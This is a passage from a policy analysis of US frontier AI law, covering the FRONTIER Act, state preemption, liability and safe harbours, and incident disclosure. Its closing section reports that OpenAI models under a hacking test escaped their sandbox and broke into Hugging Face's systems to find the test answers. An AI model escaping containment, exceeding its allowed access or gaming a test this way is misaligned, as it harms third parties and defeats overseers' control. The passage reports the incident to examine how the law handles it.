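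Trade associations, civil society groups and unions all criticized the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The sponsors had released the draft to collect objections, and they introduced a different bill seven weeks later.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced on July 23, 2026, has a narrower preemption clause and would give the federal government stronger powers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas SB 53 mostly lets a company decide what its framework contains.

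The duties increase with a company's size. A "large" frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own framework. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether its precautions were adequate. The test for adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

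The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison. SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General go to court, but it would not have let any official order a suspension directly.

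This power would also limit the federal government. In June 2026, according to Bullock, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Under that procedure, Anthropic would have had a right to a hearing and court review.

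### What states could still do under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits, and incident reporting. Disclosure and incident reporting make up most of the minimal core, and outside audits are the main addition Illinois made to it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets.

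The clause covers requirements to disclose, hire an auditor or report an incident, but it seems to leave states free to pass several of the stronger rules. These include a duty of reasonable care, a shutdown requirement, and a ban on unreasonably risky releases, with developers judging the risk themselves. So California would lose SB 53's published frameworks but could apparently pass the strictest parts of SB 1047. It couldn't require developers to get an outside body's approval before release, because the clause also covers certification.

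A developer would probably challenge any such law by arguing that a state release ban obstructs the federal emergency procedure. It could also cite the savings clause, which protects state rules on the use of AI only if they impose no duties on developers about "model development, training, evaluation, or release". This limit suggests the sponsors may have wanted to preempt more state law than the text expressly does. A court could rule for either side, and a governor who doubted that a strict law would survive would have another reason to veto it.

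The clause would probably also replace architecture-neutral state reporting rules with a federal rule based on training compute. The federal duty to report incidents would apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the ban on state incident reporting covers safety incidents involving any "AI model". A state that required every AI developer to report deaths, whatever the size or design of the system, would therefore probably lose that rule. It could still ask a hospital to report a death caused by the AI it used, because the clause allows states to regulate users.

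The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute, the Under Secretary couldn't extend the law to cover those models, and states might not be able to regulate them in the three barred areas.

The act also doesn't define "new." If it refers to laws passed after the act, SB 53 would survive, though the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise. If it means any duty that federal law doesn't already impose, Illinois might keep an audit that duplicates the federal one.

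The FRONTIER Act drops the June draft's three-year limit, so its ban on state laws would last until Congress repealed it. This is a large change, but the ban's narrower scope has attracted more attention. The advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the Act because the sponsors had limited preemption to risks that the federal rules addressed, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Another statement there quotes a supporter who wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The Act does not provide for this, even though developers would have at least a year before their main federal duties began.

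Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, called it "only the first step" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), but only Congress could take the next step in the three barred areas. The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action.

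### The Senate talks and the November proposals

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed stronger rules than any state has enacted. Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. Under their plan, the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the plan would also override state AI laws.

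The senators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could check how much state law they meant to displace or how real the power to block would be. One version would have let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that Trump's opposition to regulation made agreement harder.

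Democrats then put forward separate plans. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). On November 19, Trahan proposed revisions that would keep stronger state laws in force, and an outline for a SAFE AI Act took the same approach.

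Keeping stronger state laws would make the federal rules a minimum, as HIPAA's are, but Republicans would lose much of what they had bargained for. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, so he may not accept a bill that gives up most of it.

| Proposal | Federal rules for frontier developers | State laws displaced | Room left for states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Most AI laws, for ten years and later five | General laws, and laws that make AI easier to use |
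| Executive order, December 2025 | None | None by itself | Full, apart from lawsuits and pressure over funding |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Frameworks, incident reports, and audits of whether precautions are adequate | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | General laws and rules on the use of AI |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar duties, plus power to suspend a model | Rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Apparently a duty of care, shutdown rules and some release bans |
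| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care and power to block a model | State AI laws, to an unpublished extent | Unknown |
| Trahan revisions and SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Not final | None that are stronger than the federal rules | Stronger laws on the same subjects |

Since the moratorium failed, supporters of preemption have had to offer more and more federal regulation in exchange. This is some evidence that state laws strengthen federal proposals, because they give companies something they want Congress to remove. But the alarm over the Mythos model in April 2026 could explain much of the change. Trahan gave it as a reason for supporting a federal bill.

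None of these bills has become law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

### The case for one national rule

Companies already face reporting deadlines and filing requirements that vary by state, and only Illinois requires an audit. If twenty more states passed their own laws, a developer might have to apply twenty definitions of a frontier model and answer to twenty regulators. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* presents the supporters' view that consistent standards would reduce this fragmentation and support innovation.

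So far, the burden looks small. The three state laws share most of their text, and their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company can meet every reporting deadline by following the shortest one. The argument is more persuasive about the future, especially if states adopt different compute thresholds or require incompatible tests.

Effects across state lines are a better reason for national rules. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bloomberg Government, Obernolte and Trahan argue that AI's risks cross state lines. State regulation also affects people elsewhere. Developers usually train one model for the whole country, so a California rule about training changes the product that people in Ohio get, even though they can't vote in California.

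This argument is stronger for stricter rules. If a safety framework is published in California, people in Ohio can read it too, and it places almost no burden on them. If California stopped the training of a useful model, people in Ohio would also lose its benefits. The case for letting states require disclosure is therefore stronger than the case for letting them block models, yet the FRONTIER Act's clause comes close to doing the reverse.

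Federal agencies also have more expertise than state ones. Bullock doubts that Illinois can run a demanding audit scheme, because developers will choose and pay their auditors, who may compete to be lenient. The Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules to prevent this. He also points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare, general framework. A federal agency with power to set minimum standards could require more.

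These are good reasons for a federal law, but they don't require Congress to ban stricter state laws. The Commerce Department could license auditors and set minimum standards while Illinois kept its audit requirement. Only the arguments about conflicting duties and effects on other states support a legal maximum, and only for rules that actually conflict or affect people in other states.

A ceiling would also stop the state experiments that Congress has been copying. Bullock notes that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that OpenAI has proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt state laws as national ones. CSIS similarly describes the state laws as a possible blueprint for a federal law that preempts them. If Congress had copied SB 53 and preempted the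 states in late 2025, however, Illinois couldn't have enacted its audit law, leaving Congress no state audit law to learn from.

### Whether a strong ceiling can beat a weak floor

A strong federal ceiling could protect people better than a weak federal floor. On the earlier scale from 0 to 10, SB 53 is at 3 and the Illinois law is at 4. Suppose Congress sets either a floor of 3 or a ceiling of 6, and the ceiling would also be the minimum everywhere. Developers sell much the same models across the country, so we can assume for simplicity that everyone benefits from the strictest law in force.

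With the floor, the strictest state might stay at 4 or eventually reach 8. If it has a 30 percent chance of reaching 8, the average is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8, or 5.2, so the ceiling of 6 is better. But the ceiling protects people only if federal officials enforce it, because states can't step in with their own rules. If the chance of federal enforcement is 80 percent, the ceiling averages 0.8 × 6, or 4.8, and the floor is better.

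| Chance that some state reaches 8 | Average value of the floor | Federal enforcement needed for the ceiling to win |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | More than 73% |
| 30% | 5.2 | More than 87% |
| 60% | 6.4 | The ceiling can't win |

The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that states fully enforce their own laws. If states enforced them badly, as Bullock fears, the floor would be worth less. For example, if the strictest state achieved only three quarters of its law's intended effect, the floor in the middle row would be worth 3.9, and the ceiling would be worth more whenever the chance of federal enforcement was above 65 percent.

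There is reason to doubt that these schemes would be enforced. Bullock wrote in July 2026 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run most of them, had generally been doubtful of AI safety concerns. Bullock still saw value in creating the legal powers early, since a later administration might use them. The FRONTIER Act reduces the risk of non-enforcement by letting state attorneys general who opt in sue developers for violating the federal disclosure and audit rules. But they couldn't issue an emergency order, the act's strongest power, which would depend on one federal official.

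California's governor vetoed one strict state bill, and New York's replaced another with something close to SB 53. If no state is likely to go beyond 4 in the next few years, a federal law with a real duty of care and a power to block models would be worth having even if it barred stricter state laws, because it would provide strong rules now and remove only a small chance of strong state rules later. A federal copy of SB 53 with the same bar would not be worth it, because it would add little to what Californians and New Yorkers already have and would cancel the Illinois audit.

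The hardest case is a bill that starts with strong duties but is weakened in negotiation. Companies have reason to keep supporting preemption while opposing the duties that justify it, so the final bill could preempt state law as the June draft would but impose only the duties in SB 53. The Senate plan is especially vulnerable because its strongest provisions were still under discussion when the talks stalled.

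The timing of a federal ceiling matters as much as its strength. Bullock fears that Congress could lock in a framework that is good for 2026 but inadequate for later systems. CAN-SPAM shows how long a federal compromise can last, and frontier AI has changed much faster than email. A ceiling of 6 may be generous when Congress passes it and too low three years later. An expiry date helps because the ceiling would lapse unless Congress renewed it, whereas the FRONTIER Act's ceiling would stay in place until Congress removed it.

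Congress could also delay preemption until federal rules are in force and officials have shown that the rules work at least as well as the state laws they would replace. California's SB 53 already does something similar for incident reports, allowing a federal standard to substitute for the state's only after the state approves it.

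## Liability: a second safeguard or a price paid for disclosure

If Congress stopped states from regulating frontier developers, people injured by an AI system might still be able to sue. The June 2026 federal draft, for instance, would have preserved negligence claims. These claims are part of tort law, which lets injured people recover money from whoever is legally responsible and already applies to AI companies without a new statute. A disclosure law could give injured people better evidence, but legislators could also limit lawsuits in exchange for disclosure. At least one leading developer has backed a bill that would do so.

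### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because the doctors can't see the patient's records. The family sues the company that developed the model.

To win a negligence claim, the family must prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the death through that failure. Much of the evidence of carelessness may be in the company's own files. On causation, the developer will argue that the criminals could have used another model and that they alone chose to attack a hospital. Courts sometimes hold a company responsible for someone else's crime, but usually only if the crime was foreseeable.

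Under strict liability, the family would have to prove that the developer's activity caused the death, but not that the developer was careless. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and they would have to extend it to cover AI.

Under product liability, which covers defective products, the family might argue that the model's design was unsafe or its warnings inadequate. In many states they would have to show that a safer design was feasible. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design.

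California has since removed one possible defence with AB 316, which Newsom signed in October 2025. The bill's single operative sentence, quoted in a University of San Diego letter to Newsom (2025), stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Even in California, the family would still have to prove its case.

Liability is architecture-neutral because it depends on harm. A court may examine a model's design to decide whether it was defective, but the same law applies to every design, and legislators don't have to predict the danger. They lose this advantage if they write special liability rules for frontier models, because they then need a threshold to decide which models count.

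### Whether most sides accept liability

In principle, liability should appeal to people with very different views of AI. Those who expect AI to be mostly harmless can support it because a harmless product won't cost its maker much in damages, while those who expect disasters want developers to have a financial reason to prevent them. The public also seems to dislike exemptions. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who said that 90 percent of the people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. But the poll comes from an advocacy group, and people can oppose an exemption without wanting new grounds to sue.

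Agreement has been much harder to reach when a bill includes liability. In 2023 Senator Scott Wiener published an outline of what became SB 1047, and his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, promised "strong liability" for damage from foreseeable safety risks. By May 2024 he had told critics, in an open letter on the website Safe Secure AI, that he had rejected automatic liability for damage. When he added transparency rules to SB 53 in 2025, he ended one social media message with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

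Wiener explained the change on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025) a few weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. He called SB 1047 "a liability law" that would have exposed developers to liability if they skipped safety testing and something went wrong. "That didn't fly," he said, so SB 53 became "a transparency law".

That description simplifies SB 1047 somewhat, because only the Attorney General could have sued developers for breaking its safety rules. But its duty of reasonable care would probably have helped private claimants. California courts can presume a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety statute and caused the kind of injury legislators wanted to prevent. SB 1047 would have given the hospital patient's family a statutory duty to rely on. Without it, they would have to convince a court of what care the common law requires.

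Opponents had reasons beyond cost. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes their fear that companies such as Meta would stop releasing models openly to reduce their liability, leaving start-ups and academics with nothing to build on. Developers can't monitor or withdraw a model once strangers have downloaded it, so the same liability rule burdens developers of open models more than developers of closed ones. Whether that extra burden is fair depends on how dangerous the open models are.

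The advice of Newsom's working group became the basis for SB 53. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that the group's recommendations mostly resembled the policies Newsom had just vetoed, but without any serious discussion of legal liability.

Most sides accept existing ordinary tort law but disagree about almost any change to it, whether to expand or limit liability. Wiener had already given up the liability part of SB 1047, so California's disclosure law did not crowd it out.

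### Private lawsuits under the three state laws

SB 53 created almost no new liability and left existing liability in place. In AGORA's copy of the act, only the Attorney General may sue for the civil penalties, and the act does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The same phrase appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the text of SB 315 published by the Illinois General Assembly.

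| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue for breaches of the main duties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Express statement that the act creates no private right to sue | No | Yes | Yes |
| Existing rights to sue preserved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Special provisions for whistleblowers' lawsuits | Yes | No | No |

Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, points out that SB 53, unlike the other two acts, does not expressly rule out private suits over violations. A Californian could therefore try to argue that the act allows them, but the argument would probably fail because only the Attorney General can seek the act's penalties. Illinois lawmakers added their statement ruling out private suits by amendment, as the radio station Rewind 93.5 reported, so it may have been a concession to opponents, though a small one. The patient's family could still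 bring an ordinary negligence claim in any of the three states.

Whistleblowers are the exception in California. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue the company and ask for an injunction, and a court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees. Once the employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Illinois copied the ban on retaliation but not these provisions.

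New York's act also has an unusual clause that preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. Defendants can normally argue this anyway, so the clause may change little. But "factor" is vague, and a developer might use it to blame the model's own unpredictable behaviour, an argument that California has ruled out.

SB 53 leaves the existing right to sue in place, so some criticism of its penalties is misleading. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that a $1 million maximum penalty for an event that kills fifty people comes to $20,000 per life. But that figure covers only the state's fine. Families could sue for far more in compensation, provided they could prove their claims and the company could pay.

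### When a company can't pay for the harm

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares making companies pay after an accident with making them follow rules beforehand. Liability has an advantage when companies know more than officials about the risks and how to reduce them, because it lets companies choose their own precautions. It can also be cheaper to run, since courts get involved only when someone has been hurt. Regulation has an advantage when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or might never be sued because the harm is hard to trace. Shavell thought many activities call for both.

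Frontier AI has all of these features. Developers understand their models better than any state agency does, which favours liability. But developers could cause more harm than they could pay for, and victims might struggle to find out which model a criminal had used.

The limit on what a company can pay matters even if courts work perfectly. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, which is an expected loss of $100 million. A developer with $20 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is only $20 million. A $50 million precaution that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society, but the developer would lose money by taking it.

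The gap widens as the possible disaster gets bigger. The table keeps the chance at 1 in 1,000.

| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected loss to society | Expected liability with $20 billion in assets | Expected liability with $2 trillion in assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $20 million | $2 billion |

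The small developer faces the same threat of liability whether the disaster would cost $100 billion or a hundred times as much. Large companies have much more to lose. The San Francisco Public Press put the combined market value of the five companies that SB 53 covers in the Bay Area at nearly $5.7 trillion. But market value overstates what victims could collect, because the share price would collapse after a disaster, and a company can also put risky work in a subsidiary that owns very little. No one could sue over a disaster that killed everyone.

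A published safety framework doesn't close this gap, since the company still decides how much to spend on precautions. A duty to test, or an official's power to block a release, could narrow it, because neither depends on what the company can afford to pay afterwards. Shavell's argument therefore supports adding conduct rules to liability when the worst outcomes are very large, which is what SB 1047's supporters argued for.

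### Weil's attempt to repair liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed changing tort law so that developers face the full expected cost of a catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts or legislatures should apply strict liability to harm from advanced AI systems. Developers would pay for harm even if nobody could identify a careless decision, so they would have a reason to look for precautions that a court might not have thought of.

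Courts normally reserve punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's losses, for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil's more unusual proposal is to award them when an accident small enough to compensate shows that the developer also risked a catastrophe too large to compensate.

In the example above, victims of the $100 billion disaster could never collect $80 billion of their losses, so the developer can ignore $80 million of expected loss. Suppose the same model also has a 1-in-100 chance of a smaller accident that does $50 million of damage. If a court added $8 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer could pay them from its $20 billion in assets. Their expected cost would be 0.01 × $8 billion, or $80 million, which would give the developer reason to buy the $50 million precaution.

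Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. Insurance raises the amount victims can collect. It also gives insurers a reason to inspect a developer's precautions before setting a premium, so private insurers would do part of a regulator's job.

The punitive damages would be hard to calculate. If the chance of the disaster were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right award would be $800 million. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by much more than a factor of ten, and judges and juries would have to choose a figure with little evidence from past disasters.

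They may also lack the constitutional power. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court suggested that few punitive awards should reach ten times the victim's compensation, and the award in the example is 160 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Weil's damages are based mostly on the danger to those people. A legislature could help by writing the formula into a statute, but it couldn't remove the constitutional limits.

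The proposal also relies on smaller accidents happening first. If a model's first serious failure is the catastrophe, courts will have had no earlier case in which to make the developer pay for the risk. Compulsory insurance would still help then, but insurers have almost no data on AI catastrophes and might refuse to sell the policies. If they all refused, the insurance requirement would in practice ban the models it covered. Some people would welcome that for the most dangerous models, but it would leave the decision to unelected insurers.

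Weil's version of liability would be at least as strict as much of SB 1047, so it is odd to list "liability" among the modest tools that everyone supports. Negligence law is modest partly because it is hard to use against an AI developer. Fortune (2026) reported that Weil has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, but none of the three state frontier laws contains his proposals.

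### How disclosure can strengthen a lawsuit

Disclosure could make ordinary negligence claims easier to win. SB 53 requires large developers to publish risk summaries. If those summaries had shown that the model was good at breaking into computers, the company would struggle to argue that the attack on the hospital was unforeseeable. If the company had promised in its framework to watch for such misuse and hadn't done so, the family would have evidence of carelessness.

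Courts usually let juries consider a company's violation of its own safety rules as evidence of negligence, but they don't treat those rules as the legal standard, because the company may have promised more than reasonable care requires. In California, the family could also argue that violating the framework violated SB 53, so the court should presume negligence. The company would reply that legislators passed SB 53 to inform the public, not to prevent injuries.

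People who haven't suffered physical harm might also sue. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted by the privacy association IAPP, expects consumers to use companies' disclosures as evidence of unfair or deceptive trade practices. A customer might have such a claim if they paid for a model because of a safety promise that the company wasn't keeping. The three state laws separately prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois makes an exception for good faith, and the other two states do too.

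Some of the most useful evidence will stay out of public view. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and Illinois also exempts unredacted audit reports and any auditors' working papers that the state holds. But those exemptions cover only the state's copies, so in a lawsuit the family could ask a judge to order the developer to produce its own. SB 53 and the RAISE Act help by requiring companies to retain redacted information for five years. The family would first need enough public evidence to start the case, and a published framework or a redacted audit report could be an important part of it.

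A company that expects its disclosed framework to be used in court has a reason to promise as little as possible, and the laws in California and New York let it write most of the promises itself. Liability works better when someone outside the company sets a minimum for what the framework must contain, as in the FRONTIER Act, because the company then can't protect itself by being vague.

### When disclosure replaces the lawsuit

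Legislators can also let a company use disclosure as a defence. The mildest version lets a court count compliance as some evidence of reasonable care, which courts usually do anyway. A stronger version makes the court presume the company was careful unless the victim proves otherwise. A full safe harbour ends the claim if the company met its conditions, even if the company was careless in some other way.

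Shavell argued against treating compliance with regulation as a complete defence to liability. Companies would then do only what the rules required, even though the reason for having liability is that companies know about precautions that regulators don't. This objection is stronger against a disclosure law, because a company can comply fully without taking any particular precaution.

Early versions of California's SB 813 offered developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage if a state-approved private body had certified their model. This required more than disclosure, because someone outside the company would have examined the model. But the developer would have chosen and paid the certifier, the same weakness Bullock sees in the Illinois audit. The public would also have lost lawsuits as a check on certifiers' mistakes.

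Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have required much less. A frontier developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report at release. The protocol would have needed only a "high-level summary" of subjects such as testing and cybersecurity, and nobody would have judged whether it was adequate.

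Critical harm in SB 3444 means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. The shield would therefore have protected developers only in the worst cases. Under the bill, 99 people seriously injured by a careless developer's model could sue for negligence if it did little other damage, but 100 people injured in the same way could not. The bill would have removed liability in cases where, according to Shavell's analysis, it is already too weak.

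SB 3444's liability shield would also have covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A small company whose model caused the same disaster would have had no protection, so the bill would have turned an architecture-neutral rule into one that favoured the largest developers.

OpenAI supported SB 3444. Its spokesperson said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people use the technology, according to Fortune. Weil told the magazine that the approach was "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement. In the earlier example, a developer facing $20 million in expected liability would have an incentive to spend $2 million on documents that reduced it to nearly zero, while the public would still face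 an expected loss of $100 million.

The best argument for SB 3444 is that it would have given developers a reason to publish protocols in a state that didn't require them. Illinois removed that argument when it enacted SB 315, which requires large developers to publish their frameworks. A liability shield would now mostly reward those companies for obeying the law. This is one way a modest disclosure law can protect stronger rules, since companies can't easily offer disclosure in exchange for a shield when they already have to disclose.

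The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page shows that the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, without a vote. SB 3502, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, goes in the opposite direction and would set out when people can bring product liability claims against AI developers. A business that deploys someone else's AI system would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or, in some cases, deliberately misused it. The General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3502* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Senate's AI and Social Media panel on February 18, the same day as SB 3444, and was still there in April.

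Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a similar trade of liability protection for disclosure in Congress when she introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. The bill would protect AI developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems to serve clients, as long as the developer publishes documents describing the model and how it should behave. The professional would remain responsible to the client. The bill is narrower than SB 3444, and more defensible because a trained professional can check the model's answers before they affect the client.

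Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act that September. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective designs and inadequate warnings. States could keep stronger protections. The bill would settle whether software is a product, though claimants would still have to prove that a defect caused their injuries. Its bipartisan sponsorship suggests that support for liability crosses party lines, even if it doesn't extend to the industry.

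| Proposal | Effect on lawsuits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, early versions (California) | Helps developers of certified models defend themselves | Sponsor dropped the protection; Newsom signed the rest in September 2026 |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Shields developers that publish a protocol and a report from most liability for catastrophes | Back in the Assignments Committee since May 22, 2026 |
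| RISE Act (federal) | Shields developers that publish model documents when professionals use their systems | Introduced June 2025; not enacted |
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Lets people bring federal product liability claims | Introduced September 2025; not enacted |
| SB 3502 (Illinois) | Sets out product liability claims against developers | Before a Senate panel in April 2026 |
| AB 316 (California) | Stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy | In force since January 2026 |

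Like the FRONTIER Act, both federal bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

So far, no legislature in the table has granted immunity in exchange for disclosure. The only enacted change, AB 316, helps injured people slightly. Newsom signed it two weeks after SB 53, so the disclosure law evidently didn't end California's interest in liability. But legislators had passed both bills before he signed either, which makes AB 316 weak evidence of what they would do with SB 53 already in force.

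The trade could still return through clauses that treat compliance with one law as compliance with another. In August 2025, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Newsom asking California to accept companies that followed international and federal AI safety frameworks as complying with state rules (Lehane, 2025). His request concerned regulation, not lawsuits, but SB 3444 took the same approach to its liability shield. Developers could qualify through the EU's code, testing agreements with federal agencies, or compliance with "another state's substantially similar" safety framework. If a state enacted that last clause, a developer might qualify for immunity there by following SB 53.

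## Whether disclosure produces the evidence for stronger rules

A lawsuit usually brings out the facts only after someone gets hurt. Supporters of the minimal core expect disclosure to work sooner, so that officials hear of a danger while it is still small and legislators can tighten the law before it grows. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explained that governments need to hear about serious incidents so that they can intervene "before they escalate into catastrophic outcomes". In July 2026, less than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. California officials decided that OpenAI didn't have to report the break-in.

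### From an incident to a stricter law

Several things have to happen before an incident leads to a stronger rule. The table follows the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Step | What SB 53 provides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports the incident | A duty to report within 15 days of discovering it | The developer doesn't notice the incident, or the definition leaves it out |
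| State officials understand the report | The Office of Emergency Services must review it | The report can be very brief, and the office may lack experts |
| Legislators learn about it | The office may pass reports on, and must send anonymised totals every year from January 2027 | Legislators never see the details that matter |
| Legislators tighten the law | The Department of Technology recommends changes every year | The recommendations cover only which models and companies the law applies to |

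If each step had a 70 percent chance of success, a given incident would lead to a stricter law only about 24 percent of the time. That might be enough if there were several incidents. With five independent incidents, the chance that at least one led to a stricter law would be about 75 percent. But the incidents wouldn't be independent if the definition left out a whole type of event, since every incident of that type would fail at the same step.

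An incident report to the state need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argues in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that state agencies need specialist help to evaluate such reports, and points out that the emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

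Legislators may learn even less. Officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before passing on a report, and the annual totals must leave out anything that would compromise either. Only a few companies are covered, so a total that hides their identities may have to leave out most of what happened.

Research on other disclosure laws suggests that disclosure may not produce the evidence needed for stronger rules. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined laws that require developers to describe their training data. They found that legislators often require information that doesn't serve their stated goal, fail to ensure it is accurate, or assume without good reason that it will change what companies do. For instance, a developer may have to disclose that it trained on personal information, but this doesn't let people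 check whether their own data was included.

Disclosures about training data are hard to check because outsiders can't reconstruct the data just by prompting the model. Incident reports are also hard to check, since officials may have no reason to ask about a failure inside a company's own network if the company doesn't report it. SB 53's whistleblower protections are meant to help bring such failures to light, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that the penalty for violating such protections in California is $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of the act.

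### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a popular website for sharing AI models and data. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California State Assembly briefing paper, reports that two OpenAI models carried out about 17,600 hacking actions on the internet from July 9 to July 13, 2026, and got into some of Hugging Face's internal systems. One model was already public and the other was unreleased.

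OpenAI had been running an internal test of how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. It had meant to keep the models in an isolated environment, but they got out and looked for the test answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might have.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing, the public broadcaster KQED reported in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face described the attack publicly on July 16, and OpenAI explained its part on July 21. So the first step in the chain, noticing the incident, depended on the victim.

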